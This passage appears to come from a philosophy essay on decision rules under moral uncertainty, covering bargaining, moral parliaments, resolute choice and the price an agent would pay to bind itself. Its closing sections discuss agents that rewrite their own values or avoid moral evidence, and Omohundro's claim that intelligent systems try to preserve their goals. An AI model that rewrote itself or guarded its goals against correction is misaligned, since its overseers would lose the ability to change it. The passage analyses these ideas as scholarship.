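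The rule behaves this way because it violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom requires that if one option is at least as good as another, and we mix each with the same third option in the same proportions, the first mixture is at least as good as the second. Here the clinic is as good as the sanctuary, since both have a product of 0. But if we mix each half-and-half with the clinic, the first mixture is still the clinic, with a product of 0, while the second is the coin toss, with a product of 0.5, so the rule ranks the second higher.

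Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the Nash rule's violation of independence to show that it isn't a version of MEC, since every version of MEC satisfies that axiom. They don't count the violation itself as an objection, because any real alternative to MEC must violate at least one of the axioms. Repeated tossing is a more concrete problem, though there is disagreement about whether it counts against the preference for lotteries or against the habit of reconsidering.

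The same problem can arise without a coin toss. Suppose the agent has a budget of 1 to divide between a cause that T1 supports and one that T2 supports. A harvest report will show which cause benefits twice as much from each unit of money, and the two results are equally likely on both theories. If the agent bargains after the report, it splits the budget equally despite the doubling, because the Nash rule ignores the scale of a theory's values. The split is worth 1 on the theory whose cause benefits more and 0.5 on the other, so its expected value before the report is 0.75 on each theory. A plan to give everything to whichever cause benefits more has an expected value of ½ × 2 = 1 on each theory.

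The Nash rule selects that plan in advance. But when the report arrives, the plan leaves one theory with nothing, and the agent goes back to an equal split. Tom and Eve's deal over the size of the universe would break down in the same way if they could renegotiate it.

### Reopening the bargain after moral evidence

Now suppose the news is about morality. The agent again has a budget of 1 and credence ½ in each of two theories. On each theory, an outcome's value is the share of the budget that theory controls, and the disagreement point has value zero. The agent will read an argument that is equally likely to favour either theory, after which it will have credence 0.8 in the favoured theory.

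Suppose the agent bargains afresh after reading. If x is the favoured theory's share, it maximises x^0.8 × (1 − x)^0.2. The maximum is where

0.8/x = 0.2/(1 − x)

so 0.8 − 0.8x = 0.2x and x = 0.8. The favoured theory gets 0.8 of the budget and the other gets 0.2.

If T1 is true, the argument favours T1 with probability 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. So bargaining afresh is worth, in advance, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on T1, and the same on T2 by symmetry.

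Next, suppose the agent bargains over plans before reading. A plan gives T1 a share x if the argument favours T1 and a share y if it favours T2. Its expected values are

V₁ = 0.8x + 0.2y

V₂ = 0.2(1 − x) + 0.8(1 − y)

V₁ and V₂ add up to 1 + 0.6x − 0.6y, which is at most 1.6, when x = 1 and y = 0. With equal credences, the Nash product is √(V₁ × V₂). Two numbers that add up to no more than 1.6 have the largest product when both are 0.8. The plan with x = 1 and y = 0 is worth 0.8 on each theory, so the best plan gives the favoured theory everything.

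The agent won't carry out this plan if it can bargain again. After an argument for T1, the plan has a product of 1^0.8 × 0^0.2 = 0, so the agent moves a fifth of the budget back to T2. Bargaining afresh violates plan dominance, because it is worth 0.68 on both theories, while the plan is worth 0.8 on both.

The loss depends on how much the argument changes the agent's credences. If it raises credence in the favoured theory to q, bargaining again is worth q² + (1 − q)² on each theory, while the plan is worth q.

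| Credence in the favoured theory | Bargaining afresh | Plan made beforehand | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The loss is greatest at 0.75. It disappears when the argument is conclusive, because the new bargain then also gives everything to the favoured theory.

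All these figures assume that each representative predicts the argument's result as if its own theory were true. If both instead used the agent's overall forecast, which gives each result an even chance, the plan and the new bargain would each be worth 0.5, and the agent would lose nothing by bargaining again. But plan dominance in the earlier cases relied on the same assumption as these figures.

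MEC at a rate of one to one also gives the whole budget to the favoured theory, and still does so after the argument, because 0.8 is more than 0.2. An agent that kept the bargain it made before the argument would spend its budget exactly as this MEC agent does.

### Giving each theory a share of the resources

Another approach gives each theory's representative a share of the agent's resources to bargain with. In an early sketch, Plant made each share proportional to the agent's credence in the theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues develop this into what they call Moral Marketplace Theory. Each representative can spend its theory's share as it likes, so the disagreement point is what happens if both sides spend separately. Any deal has to leave both better off than that. Credences determine only the shares, so the Nash product no longer needs them as exponents.

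The motivating case is Jane, who is unsure whether to give her fortune to a deworming programme or to local soup kitchens. Suppose she has credence 0.6 in a theory on which a dollar does five times as much good if it goes to deworming, and 0.4 in a theory on which it does five times as much good if it goes to soup kitchens. If she follows MEC and treats the theories' units as equal, she gives everything to deworming. On the marketplace account, she gives 60% to deworming and 40% to the soup kitchens, because no trade would be better by both theories' standards.

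A deal can replace the proportional split. In the earlier case of fertility and contraception programmes, let f, c and m be the shares of Jane's money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues value this allocation at 10f − 10c + 3m on total utilitarianism and −10f + 10c + 3m on anti-natalism. Spending separately is worth 0 on both. The product of the two values is 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is largest when all the money goes to nets.

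For choices that Jane can't divide, the disagreement point is a lottery weighted by her credences, as it is in the parliament. If the representatives can't agree on an option, Jane acts on the result of the lottery in one version of the account. In another, she takes the option the lottery is most likely to select. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open which version is better.

The second version avoids the repeated tossing because it has no lottery to run again. It permits either the clinic or the sanctuary. But when two theories simply disagree about two options, it follows the more credible theory. In Gustafsson's Case Two, the agent therefore goes up at both nodes and violates plan dominance.

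Lloyd's property rights theory starts from the same proportional shares. In the budget example, its representatives could sign a contract to bet on the argument, with the winner taking the whole budget. The bet is worth 0.8 to each, so both would sign. But Lloyd's agent honours only deals the representatives would have made with its current evidence, and the loser would not have signed this one given that evidence. The agent would then divide the budget 0.8 to 0.2, as if it had bargained afresh.

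### Who owns the savings?

Proportional shares raise the question of who owns unspent money when the agent's credences change. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories, T1 and T2, and gives each theory's representative half of its budget. T1's representative spends its half at once, while T2's saves. The agent's credence in T1 then rises to 0.8. Does the saved half still belong to T2?

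Kaczmarek and colleagues don't discuss this, though it would matter to the philanthropists they have in mind. They describe how Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, divides money between "worldviews" according to its credence in them. A foundation that spends its money over decades will revise its credences many times.

There are at least three answers. First, each theory could keep what it saved. Second, the agent could divide all the remaining money by its new credences, giving T1 0.4 and T2 0.1. Third, it could apply the new credences to the whole original budget and count what each theory has already spent. T1 would then be due 0.8 in total, so it would get another 0.3, leaving T2 with 0.2. Lloyd's procedure seems to fit the third answer best, since it also gives each theory its current share of past decisions.

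Suppose both representatives know in advance that the argument from the budget example is coming but can't sign a contract about it. The table gives the expected value to each representative.

| Rule for savings | Both save | One spends, the other saves | Both spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each theory keeps its savings | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Divide what is left by the new credences | 0.68 each | spender 0.84, saver 0.34 | 0.5 each |
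| Also count past spending | 0.68 each | spender 0.74, saver 0.44 | 0.5 each |

In the second row, if one representative spends its half and the other saves, the spender gets 0.5 plus an expected 0.68 of the saved half, for a total of 0.84. The saver gets 0.68 of its own half, or 0.34. Each representative does better by spending, whatever the other does. Both therefore spend before the argument arrives, and the agent has no money left to act on what it learns about morality. Counting past spending reduces the incentive to spend early but doesn't remove it, because the agent can't recover money a representative has already spent except by deducting it from that theory's share of future income.

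If each theory keeps its savings, there is no need to rush to spend them, and the agent never has to break a plan by taking them back. But without a contract, an agent with credence 0.8 in T1 still spends half its old savings on T2, as a frozen-credence agent would. It would also have no savings for a theory it first thought of after dividing the budget, however convincing it found that theory.

An enforceable bet on the argument removes the difficulty under all three rules, because each representative would save its half for a deal worth 0.8. But the agent would then have to honour the bet despite its later credences, and an agent that bargains afresh doesn't do that.

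### How the authors rate bargaining against MEC

In the 2019 preprint, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC. Their two main reasons were bargaining's odd attitude to moral risk and the problem of small worlds. Greaves had similarly called bargaining slightly inferior, if anything. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves still tentatively rated MEC higher in the abstract of their 2023 working paper, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*.

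In the journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead say it is an open question which approach is better.

The preprint named resistance to fanaticism as the most plausible reason to prefer bargaining. The Nash rule is less prone to fanaticism than MEC because it ignores the scale of each theory's values, but it can still be fanatical. Suppose T1 has credence 0.99 and ranks option A above option B by one unit, while T2 has credence 0.01 and ranks B above A by one unit. If the disagreement point is as bad as A on T2 but 100 units worse than B on T1, the rule selects B because the loss from disagreement is so large on T1.

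Kaczmarek and colleagues are more favourable to bargaining. They think a rule for moral uncertainty should look for good compromises between theories rather than good gambles. They see it as an advantage that their account needs no exchange rates, resists fanaticism and makes only moderate demands on people who doubt that morality is very demanding. They present the account as a starting point for further work.

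Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare bargaining with a version of MEC that sets exchange rates by normalising the theories, so an agent who follows that version can also abandon its plans when its options change. An agent who follows MEC with fixed rates keeps to its plan for Jenny's money, the harvest report and the budget, so this version is harder for bargaining to match on consistency.

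## Can sophisticated or resolute choice solve the problem?

In several of the earlier examples, the agent dropped a plan that was better on every theory. A defender of moral parliaments or Nash bargaining could say that the rule was fine but the agent used it badly by reconsidering at every node. Perhaps the agent should look further ahead, or keep to its plan.

### Three choosers in two trees

We can test this on Case Two and the trade between Near and Far. In Case Two, going up gains one unit on the theory that the new argument supports and loses three on the other. In the trade, Far's delegates concede Alice's holiday in June in return for her bonus in December. The table gives expected values for an agent that uses a moral parliament and starts with equal credence in both theories.

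| Chooser | Case Two, on T1 | Case Two, on T2 | Trade, on Near | Trade, on Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.4 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 5 |
| Sophisticated | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Resolute | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

In Case Two, the naive chooser plans to go down at both nodes, but a new parliament votes to go up once the argument arrives. In the trade, Far's delegates give up the holiday, but Near's delegates still vote against them in December.

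A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices by backward induction. It starts at the last choice nodes, works out what it would choose at each, and replaces the node with the outcome of that choice. It then does the same one step earlier, and so on back to the present. In the trade, Far's delegates foresee that Near's would break the deal in December, so they refuse to concede the holiday, and both issues go to a coin toss.

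Foresight stops Near's delegates from cheating Far's. As a result, Far's side gains half a unit and Near's side loses five. Alice's expected choiceworthiness is therefore lower than if she had been naive, unless one unit on Far is worth more than ten on Near.

Foresight makes no difference in Case Two. The agent knows it will go up at either node, but it has no choice to make before the argument arrives. Gustafsson considers adding an earlier choice between Case Two's tree and an identical one, but both options lead to the same loss. Foresight helped Ulysses because he had a mast and a crew to restrain him. Without a similar device, a sophisticated agent can predict its later choices but can't change them.

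The resolute chooser goes down at both nodes and honours the trade. A resolute agent who follows My Favourite Theory also avoids the dominated plan in Case Two, but with a less even result for the two theories. This agent adopts the best plan according to either T1 or T2. T1's best plan is to go up at node a and down at node b, which is worth 4.6 on T1 and 2.8 on T2, while T2's best plan is worth 2.8 on T1 and 4.6 on T2.

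Backward induction assumes that the agent will choose rationally at every later node, including nodes it could reach only by choosing irrationally first. Gustafsson doubts that rationality requires an agent to keep trusting itself after such a mistake. In one money pump with repeated offers, the agent can escape by predicting a few irrational choices at such nodes. He therefore prefers pumps in which the choice that backward induction recommends ends the sequence. The academic's case is one of these, because paying the dean $20 at the first offer ends the sequence. Case Two doesn't raise the problem, because the agent makes only one choice on each branch.

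### Agents trained to look ahead

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) built agents that evaluate actions in the sophisticated way. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the single reward with a measure of choiceworthiness for each moral theory. They observed that philosophers usually use moral theories to assess whole possible worlds, whereas an agent like this takes many small steps, each of which affects the moral choices it faces later.

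Each theory i gives an action a in a state s the score Qᵢ(s, a). This is the total choiceworthiness that the theory expects if the agent takes that action now and follows the compromise between the theories from then on. During training, the score moves towards

Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

Here Wᵢ is the choiceworthiness of the present step according to theory i, s′ is the next state, γᵢ is the theory's discount factor, and a′ is the action the compromise selects in the next state. Ordinary Q-learning would replace a′ with the action that is best according to theory i. Ecoffet and Lehman rejected this approach because it would make the scores unrealistically optimistic.

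Q-learning makes the naive chooser's mistake of assuming that each theory's favourite action will be taken later. Suppose a risky action leads to a state where the compromise will follow T2 and choose an action worth 0 on T1, although T1's favourite action there would be worth 10. A safer action is worth 4 on T1. Q-learning would score the risky action at 10 on T1, so T1 would favour it. Ecoffet and Lehman's method would score it at 0, so T1 would favour the safer one.

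They tried two ways of reaching the compromise. One is *Nash voting*, in which each theory gets the same budget of votes for a whole episode and can spend them for or against any action. The agent weights each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. The method is named after Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, and is different from Nash bargaining.

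A budget like this could preserve Alice's trade without any promises. If Near spends all its votes on the holiday while Far saves all its votes for the bonus, each gets 10. Near can't win both issues, because any votes it spends in June leave it with too few in December. But the budget doesn't help in Case Two. If the agent's credences follow the new argument, the theory with credence 0.6 has nothing later to save its votes for, so it spends them all and the agent goes up. Ecoffet and Lehman noted that raising the stakes for one theory may not increase its influence under Nash voting, and that an action may have no chance of winning unless it is some theory's favourite.

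*Variance voting* rescales the scores so that each theory has the same spread, then picks the action with the highest credence-weighted total. It averages each theory's variance over all the states the agent can encounter under its policy, whereas the variance normalisation that failed in Case Two measures the spread separately at each choice. In Case Two, T1's scores have a variance of 0.25 at node a and 2.25 at node b, for an average of 1.25. T2's average is the same, so the exchange rate is one to one at both nodes. Going up scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and going down scores 4, so the agent goes down both times.

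Once the variances stop changing, training on the separate theories is equivalent to training on a single reward that adds them up with fixed weights. Variance voting is then equivalent to MEC with fixed exchange rates, which is why it avoids the dominated plan.

Ecoffet and Lehman trained their agents in small grid worlds based on trolley problems, which typically ask whether to harm one person to save several. They reported that moral uncertainty helped curb the extreme behaviour that comes from committing to a single theory. Nash voting often had trouble reaching a stable equilibrium, though adding irrelevant options affected it less than it affected variance voting. These were frozen-credence agents, since the designers set their credences in advance and never changed them. Ecoffet and Lehman described agents that revise their own credences from experience as an ambitious direction for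 research.

### Should a choice look only forward?

A budget of votes makes December's choice depend on how the theories voted in June. Variance voting makes the choice at node a depend on what the agent would have faced at node b. Both violate separability, the requirement that a choice depend only on what the agent can still reach.

The best-known argument for looking only forward is in the economist Peter Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). Hammond assumes that an agent behaves in the remaining part of a decision tree as it would if that part were the whole tree, and that its choices depend only on which consequences are available, not on how the tree arranges them.

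Suppose an agent would choose A over B. Now add a chance event before that choice, so that the agent reaches it with probability p and otherwise gets C. An agent that looks only forward still chooses A when it gets there. If the arrangement of the decision tree makes no difference, the agent must make the same choice when it decides before the chance event. It must therefore prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same probabilities, as the independence axiom requires. Adding a continuity condition, Hammond concludes that the agent must maximise expected utility. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, returns to the subject, again using finite decision trees and their continuations.

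MEC with fixed exchange rates passes Hammond's test, but the Nash rule violates independence. An agent using the Nash rule must either consider the past or get different results depending on whether it chooses before or after a chance event. The agent that kept tossing a coin between the clinic and the sanctuary considered only the future, so it faced the same choice after every toss.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the requirement that agents of this kind look only forward. He argues that a risk the agent has borne remains relevant even if it didn't materialise. The agent should therefore derive its later preferences from its earlier ones, taking into account the risks it has borne. If the coin lands on the clinic, the agent builds the clinic, because T2 has already had an even chance of getting the sanctuary.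 Jenny kept to her plan in a similar way, by continuing to score whole plans after the first month.

Machina's agent doesn't act against its preferences, because those preferences already take account of what might have happened. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) instead has the agent adjust its later choices to fit the plan. He argues that resolute choosers can avoid exploitation whenever sophisticated choosers can, and that they give up less to do so because they don't need a commitment device. In the trade, Alice gets 10 on each theory if she is resolute and 5.5 if she is sophisticated.

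According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McClennen and David Gauthier think a rational agent follows the way of deliberating that best serves their concerns, even when it calls for an act that doesn't. This view has a controversial implication in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to be paid, and by the afternoon the money will already be in your account or not. If you expect to change your mind, you probably can't form the intention. McClennen and Gauthier say a rational agent can form this plan, collect the money, and then drink the toxin, which many people find absurd.

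Alice's trade is a better case for resolve than the toxin is. Drinking the toxin does nobody any good, whereas keeping the deal in December is 0.5 worse on Near but 5 better on Far, and she thinks the two theories are equally likely to be true.

Gustafsson isn't persuaded by the argument that a resolute agent should keep to a plan because doing so is better than never having adopted it. In June, that comparison gives Near's delegates a good reason to make the trade, because they get 10 with the plan and 5.5 without it. But by December they have already won the holiday and can get 10.5 by abandoning the plan, so their reason for adopting it no longer favours keeping to it.

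### Wise choice

Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed a middle course, *wise choice*, which sometimes takes the past into account but never requires an agent to choose an option it ranks lower. A plan is permissible if the agent would never have a reason to depart from it after starting, and if no other plan that meets this condition has a better outcome.

A case from the philosopher John Broome, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows where this helps. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither is better and they aren't equally good. It is then permissible for Abraham to set out, and also to turn back at the foot of the mountain, since saving Isaac is still no worse than obeying. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because by then he has damaged Isaac's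 trust. If Abraham looks only forward, he can make two permissible choices and end up with a worse outcome than one he passed up.

Wise choice forbids Abraham to set out and then turn back, because he could have saved Isaac in a better way by staying at home. It still permits him to stay at home, or to set out and obey. At the foot of the mountain, he only has to remember that he has already ruled out the plan to turn back, and he doesn't have to choose an option he ranks lower.

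Whether this works in Case Two depends on how the agent handles conflict between theories. Under My Favourite Theory, the agent ranks going up above going down at both nodes. It would always have a reason to abandon a plan to go down, so the only plan left is the dominated one, going up at both nodes. Another agent might rank one option above another only when all its theories agree. At node a they disagree, so this agent has no reason there to depart from any plan. Before the argument arrives, both theories rank going up at both nodes below going down at both, so wise choice excludes going up at both and permits the other three plans.

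In December, this agent also has no reason to break Alice's trade, because Near and Far disagree about the bonus. But it gets very little guidance. It may follow Near on both issues or Far on both, and it may follow T2 even with credence 0.99 in T1.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, use wise choice for a related problem. They explore the view that we should set aside consequences we have no idea how to assess, such as the far-future effects of a donation to a malaria charity. The view can rank options in a circle, because different comparisons set aside different consequences. To avoid being money-pumped, their agent first eliminates plans that fail on an ordinary consequentialist ranking and then chooses among the rest, so it may reject an option that the view alone would favour. They think this is a small departure from purely forward-looking choice,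 and they find full resolute choice harder to justify. They also suspect that their approach might not recommend gathering information in some cases where it clearly should. That would be a serious gap for an agent who expects to hear new moral arguments.

### Does a resolute agent ignore moral evidence?

Gustafsson has two objections to resolute choice as a response to Case Two. One is that the resolute agent must ignore the moral evidence it receives after adopting its plan, which doesn't seem conscientious. The other is that the agent has no good reason to calculate its plans from one point in time rather than another.

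The complaint about evidence holds for the agent he has in mind. Suppose a resolute follower of My Favourite Theory adopts T1's best plan. It then follows T1 alone for the rest of the tree. However strongly the argument favours T2, short of proving it, the agent still goes down at node b, because T1 ranks going down higher there.

A resolute parliament also goes down at node b, but it has taken the argument into account. Before the argument arrived, it considered all four plans and found that a shift of 0.1 in its credences was too small to justify risking three units to gain one. If the shift were 0.3, going up at both nodes would be worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 on each theory, compared with 4 for going down, so the delegates would plan to follow the argument.

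Resolve can even make an agent more responsive to evidence. In the earlier budget example, an agent that kept to the Nash rule's best plan would give the whole budget to whichever theory the argument favoured, while one that bargained afresh would give that theory only 0.8 of the budget. Alice's plan to follow the essay under MEC would also have her respond to evidence.

Gustafsson's objection therefore applies to plans that prescribe the same action whatever the agent learns, when it would have been better to let the action depend on what she learns. One example is the unconditional version of Alice's trade, under which her bonus went to Far even after her credence in it had fallen to 0.05. The fault in such cases is in the plan rather than in the agent's resolve to follow it.

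Unexpected evidence is harder to deal with. A plan can include a branch for an essay Alice knows is coming, but not for a theory she has never thought of. Suppose in November she hears a convincing argument that she ought to spend her bonus on wild animals. If she keeps to June's trade, she ignores moral evidence in the way Gustafsson describes. If she makes a new plan whenever something unexpected happens, she may find a reason to abandon the old one every December.

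Michael Bratman's account of planning leaves some room for judgement about when to keep to a plan. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, we have a general reason to keep to a plan so long as there is no problem with it, and we should ask how we will see things once the plan is complete. This works well for Strotz's worker, who will be sorry on Wednesday if she skipped Tuesday's chore. It helps less with someone who breaks a deal between moral theories. After going up at node a, a follower of My Favourite Theory still has most credence in T1, on which going up was right, and so has nothing to regret.

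### Why keep to a plan made then?

What Alice does on Friday might depend heavily on when she adopted her plan. Suppose she is resolute under My Favourite Theory. If she first planned on Wednesday, with credence 0.55 in Near, she goes to the restaurant whatever the essay says. If she had planned a year earlier, with credence 0.6 in Far, she would now buy four nets whatever the essay says. Two people with the same credences and the same choice on Friday would therefore act differently because they started planning at different times. Under MEC with fixed exchange rates, the date makes no difference, because plans made at different times prescribe the same actions for the choices that remain.

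The date matters much less in Alice's trade. If her credence in Near is p and each vote is a lottery in proportion to credence, voting on both issues separately is worth 11p according to Near and 11(1 − p) according to Far. The trade is worth 10 according to each, so it is better on both views whenever p is between 1/11 and 10/11. Alice could calculate her plan from almost any earlier date and still decide to visit her grandmother and give her bonus to strangers.

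Gustafsson could still ask why any earlier calculation should bind her in December. But in the trade, she has learned nothing since June, and MEC would also recommend keeping the deal at a wide range of exchange rates. The objection is stronger when her credences have changed a great deal and the plan didn't allow for that possibility.

### When resolve is a kind of rewriting

An agent that can edit itself could make itself keep to a plan by changing its own preferences. Whether that differs from being resolute depends on what adopting a plan does to the agent. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of this and rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments.

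| Approach | What happens when the agent adopts a plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan even if it prefers not to. | Choosing against one's overall preference is irrational. |
| Revision | It changes its preferences to favour the plan. | If it has to change them to escape the pump, the original preferences still seem irrational. |
| Constraint | It can no longer depart from the plan. | Someone who has adopted a plan seems still able to depart from it. |
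| Second-order | It gains a higher-level preference for being steadfast. | That preference should already count among its overall preferences. |
| Fine-grained | It cares about whether it has kept to the plan. | Having once adopted a plan isn't in itself a reason to follow it. |
| Conservative | It keeps to the plan unless it prefers not to. | If it has no preference either way, departing doesn't seem irrational. |

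The revision approach amounts to rewriting the agent's values, and the constraint approach amounts to binding the agent. The fine-grained approach is a smaller rewrite, which adds one value and leaves the others unchanged. The conservative approach does not help a follower of My Favourite Theory in Case Two, who prefers to depart from the plan at one node or the other. It could help an agent that ranks options only when its theories agree, because that agent never prefers to depart.

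The counter-preferential approach leaves the agent's values unchanged, but it can require the agent to act against its preferences. Bratman has moved away from this approach in some of his later work, suggesting that an agent may instead be under rational pressure to change its current preferences. On that view, a rational planner already rewrites its values to a limited extent.

Gustafsson adds that if an agent can revise its preferences or constrain itself, the decision tree should show this as a separate option, which may have drawbacks. If the drawbacks are large enough, the option is not worth taking and the agent is back in its original predicament. McClennen's resolute chooser can avoid these drawbacks if it is able to keep to a plan without altering anything.

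Within a decision tree, we may not be able to tell a resolute agent from a rewritten one. On Wednesday, Alice, who follows My Favourite Theory, could either resolve to go to the restaurant or take the pill that makes her a lifelong follower of Near. In either case she will be at the restaurant on Friday, even if the essay favours Far. Suppose that on Saturday she unexpectedly receives another £20. If she only made a resolution, she has no plan for this money and has credence 0.8 in Far, so she buys four nets, whereas if she took the pill, she goes to the restaurant again.

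The difference between making a plan and taking the pill shrinks as the plan covers more. If Alice made one plan on Wednesday for every choice she might ever face, following Near in all of them, she would always act like someone who had taken the pill. She would still believe that Far was probably true, but this would never affect what she did. A narrower edit, such as a pill that wore off after Friday's meal, could also shrink the difference.

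An agent that can edit itself may have to do so to become resolute. Suppose its procedure is to choose whatever its rule ranks best at each node. Adopting a plan doesn't change what that procedure will select later, so the agent is sophisticated at best. To become resolute, it has to replace the procedure with one that follows the adopted plan. This counts as rewriting because it changes the rule the agent will later use to choose, but it can leave the agent's theories, credences and exchange rates unchanged.

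An agent that already works this way gets 10 on each theory in Alice's trade by doing what it decided in June, so it gains nothing from a further edit. A sophisticated agent that foresees December's vote gets 5.5 on each, and would have to edit or bind itself in June to get 10.

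## When would an agent pay to bind or rewrite itself?

An agent has reason to bind itself when the gain is larger than what it gives up to do so plus the expected loss from binding itself to the wrong plan. It judges the gain by its present decision rule, comparing the plan it would have to follow with what it expects to do if it stays free. Only a sophisticated chooser has reason to bind itself, because a naive chooser doesn't foresee that it will abandon the plan, and a resolute one would follow the plan anyway.

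We can write the condition as

(1 − m) × G − m × L > c

Here G is the gain if things go as expected, and c is what the agent gives up to bind or rewrite itself. The variable m is the probability that something unforeseen makes the plan a mistake, and L is what the agent would then lose by being unable to drop it.

### What the agent would pay

In the trade over Alice's holiday and bonus, each delegation expects 5.5 without a deal and 10 with a binding one. Each would therefore give up as much as 4.5 of its own theory's units to get a binding deal. The same calculation gives a limit for the other examples.

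| Rule and example | Value if free | Value if bound | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, holiday and bonus | 5.5 on each theory | 10 on each | 4.5 on each |
| Parliament, Case Two | 3.4 on each | 4 on each | 0.6 on each |
| Nash bargaining, Jenny's two choices | 0 on each | 9 on each | 9 on each |
| Nash bargaining, dividing a budget | 0.68 on each | 0.8 on each | 0.12 on each |
| MEC with fixed rates, Alice's essay | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |

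The rows use different scales, so Jenny's 9 and the 0.12 aren't directly comparable. The whole budget is worth 1, so 0.12 is about an eighth of it.

An agent using MEC would give up nothing to bind or rewrite itself, because it already expects to follow its best plan. The exception is an agent whose theories discount from the present moment, like the one that would give up about 0.14 units today to lock in a later benefit.

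A price in money can be worse by one theory's standards than by another's. Suppose a solicitor charged half of Alice's bonus to make her deal binding. Near's delegates wouldn't mind, since they were giving up the bonus anyway. But Far's delegates would get only 5 from the remaining half, less than the 5.5 they expect without a deal, so they would refuse.

The risk of a mistake can also outweigh the gain. If Alice's delegates think binding her wrongly would lose 10 units on each theory, even a free device is worth using only when the chance of a mistake is below 4.5 ÷ 14.5, or about 31%. In the budget example, if a mistake would waste half the budget, the limit is 0.12 ÷ 0.62, or about 19%.

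### What a follower of My Favourite Theory would bind itself to

The rule an agent uses now also determines which plan it binds itself to. Take Gustafsson's Case Two again, with a shift of 0.1 in the agent's credences. Suppose the agent uses My Favourite Theory and at the start leans towards T1 so slightly that we can still calculate with credences of ½.

Staying free is worth 3.4 on each theory. Under its rule, the agent judges plans by T1, and the best plan on that theory, going up at node a and down at node b, is worth 4.6. The agent would therefore accept a loss of up to 1.2 units on T1 to bind itself to that plan.

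On T2, however, the plan is worth only 2.8, less than if the agent had not bound itself. The agent now acts on T1 alone for the rest of the tree. It has also rejected going down at both nodes, which is worth 4 on each theory, because the plan it chose is worth 4.6 on T1. A parliament with equal seats for each theory would have bound itself to that compromise.

Either binding fixes the original problem, because neither plan is dominated. Consistency therefore gives the agent a reason to bind itself to some plan, but no reason to prefer the compromise.

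If the agent had leaned very slightly towards T2 instead, it would have bound itself to T2's plan. So a difference in credence too small to notice determines how the agent will respond to an argument that is about to change its credences by much more. My Favourite Theory also ignores what the agent loses on T2 by using the device. The agent would give up one unit of value on T1 to use it even if doing so meant losing a million units on T2.

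The same incentive arises in other decision trees. By T1's standards, no way of choosing is better than following T1's best plan. So if rewriting itself took no resources, then by those standards the agent should become a permanent follower of T1 whenever new evidence might otherwise lead it to act on a rival theory, unless T1 implies that the rewrite is wrong in itself or has bad effects of its own.

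### Avoiding moral evidence

An agent usually needs a device to bind itself, such as a mast, a contract or a pill. Alice can sometimes avoid needing one by not reading the essay.

On Wednesday her favourite theory is Near. If she follows My Favourite Theory and reads the essay, she may buy nets, so reading it is worth about 8.2 on Near. If she doesn't read it, she will certainly go to the restaurant, which is worth 10. She would therefore give up to 1.8 units on Near to avoid the essay, whereas under MEC she would give up to 1.3 units to read it.

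In Case Two this wouldn't work, because the agent could tell from its options which theory the argument had favoured. In Gustafsson's Case Four, a coin decides which choice the agent faces, so the agent can no longer tell this from its options.

Suppose again that the agent follows My Favourite Theory and leans very slightly towards T1. If it ignores the argument, it goes up on heads and down on tails, which are worth 7 and 6 on T1, an average of 6.5. If it hears the argument, its expected value on T1 is only 5.3. Avoiding the argument does as well on T1 as the best possible binding, but it lowers the expected value on T2 from 5.3 to 3.5.

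The other rules give a different result.

| Rule and example | Avoid the evidence | Learn and stay free | Learn and be bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory, Case Four (on T1) | 6.5 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Parliament, Case Four (on each theory) | 5 | 5.3 | 6 |
| Nash bargaining, dividing a budget (on each theory) | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.8 |
| MEC, Alice's essay | 7.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The parliament in the second row has equal seats, meets only after the coin has landed, and settles a tied vote with another toss. Only an agent that follows My Favourite Theory has a reason to avoid hearing the argument. Agents that use this parliament or Nash bargaining do better by hearing it, and would like to bind themselves before they do.

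Ignorance is cheap, but it isn't secure. Alice can leave an essay unopened, but a friend may bring up its main argument over lunch.

### Judging the future by present values

Agents may have a reason to protect their aims even without moral uncertainty. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent evaluates its future.

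In their model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step, which can be the one it already has. A policy specifies what to do after every possible history, and a utility function scores histories.

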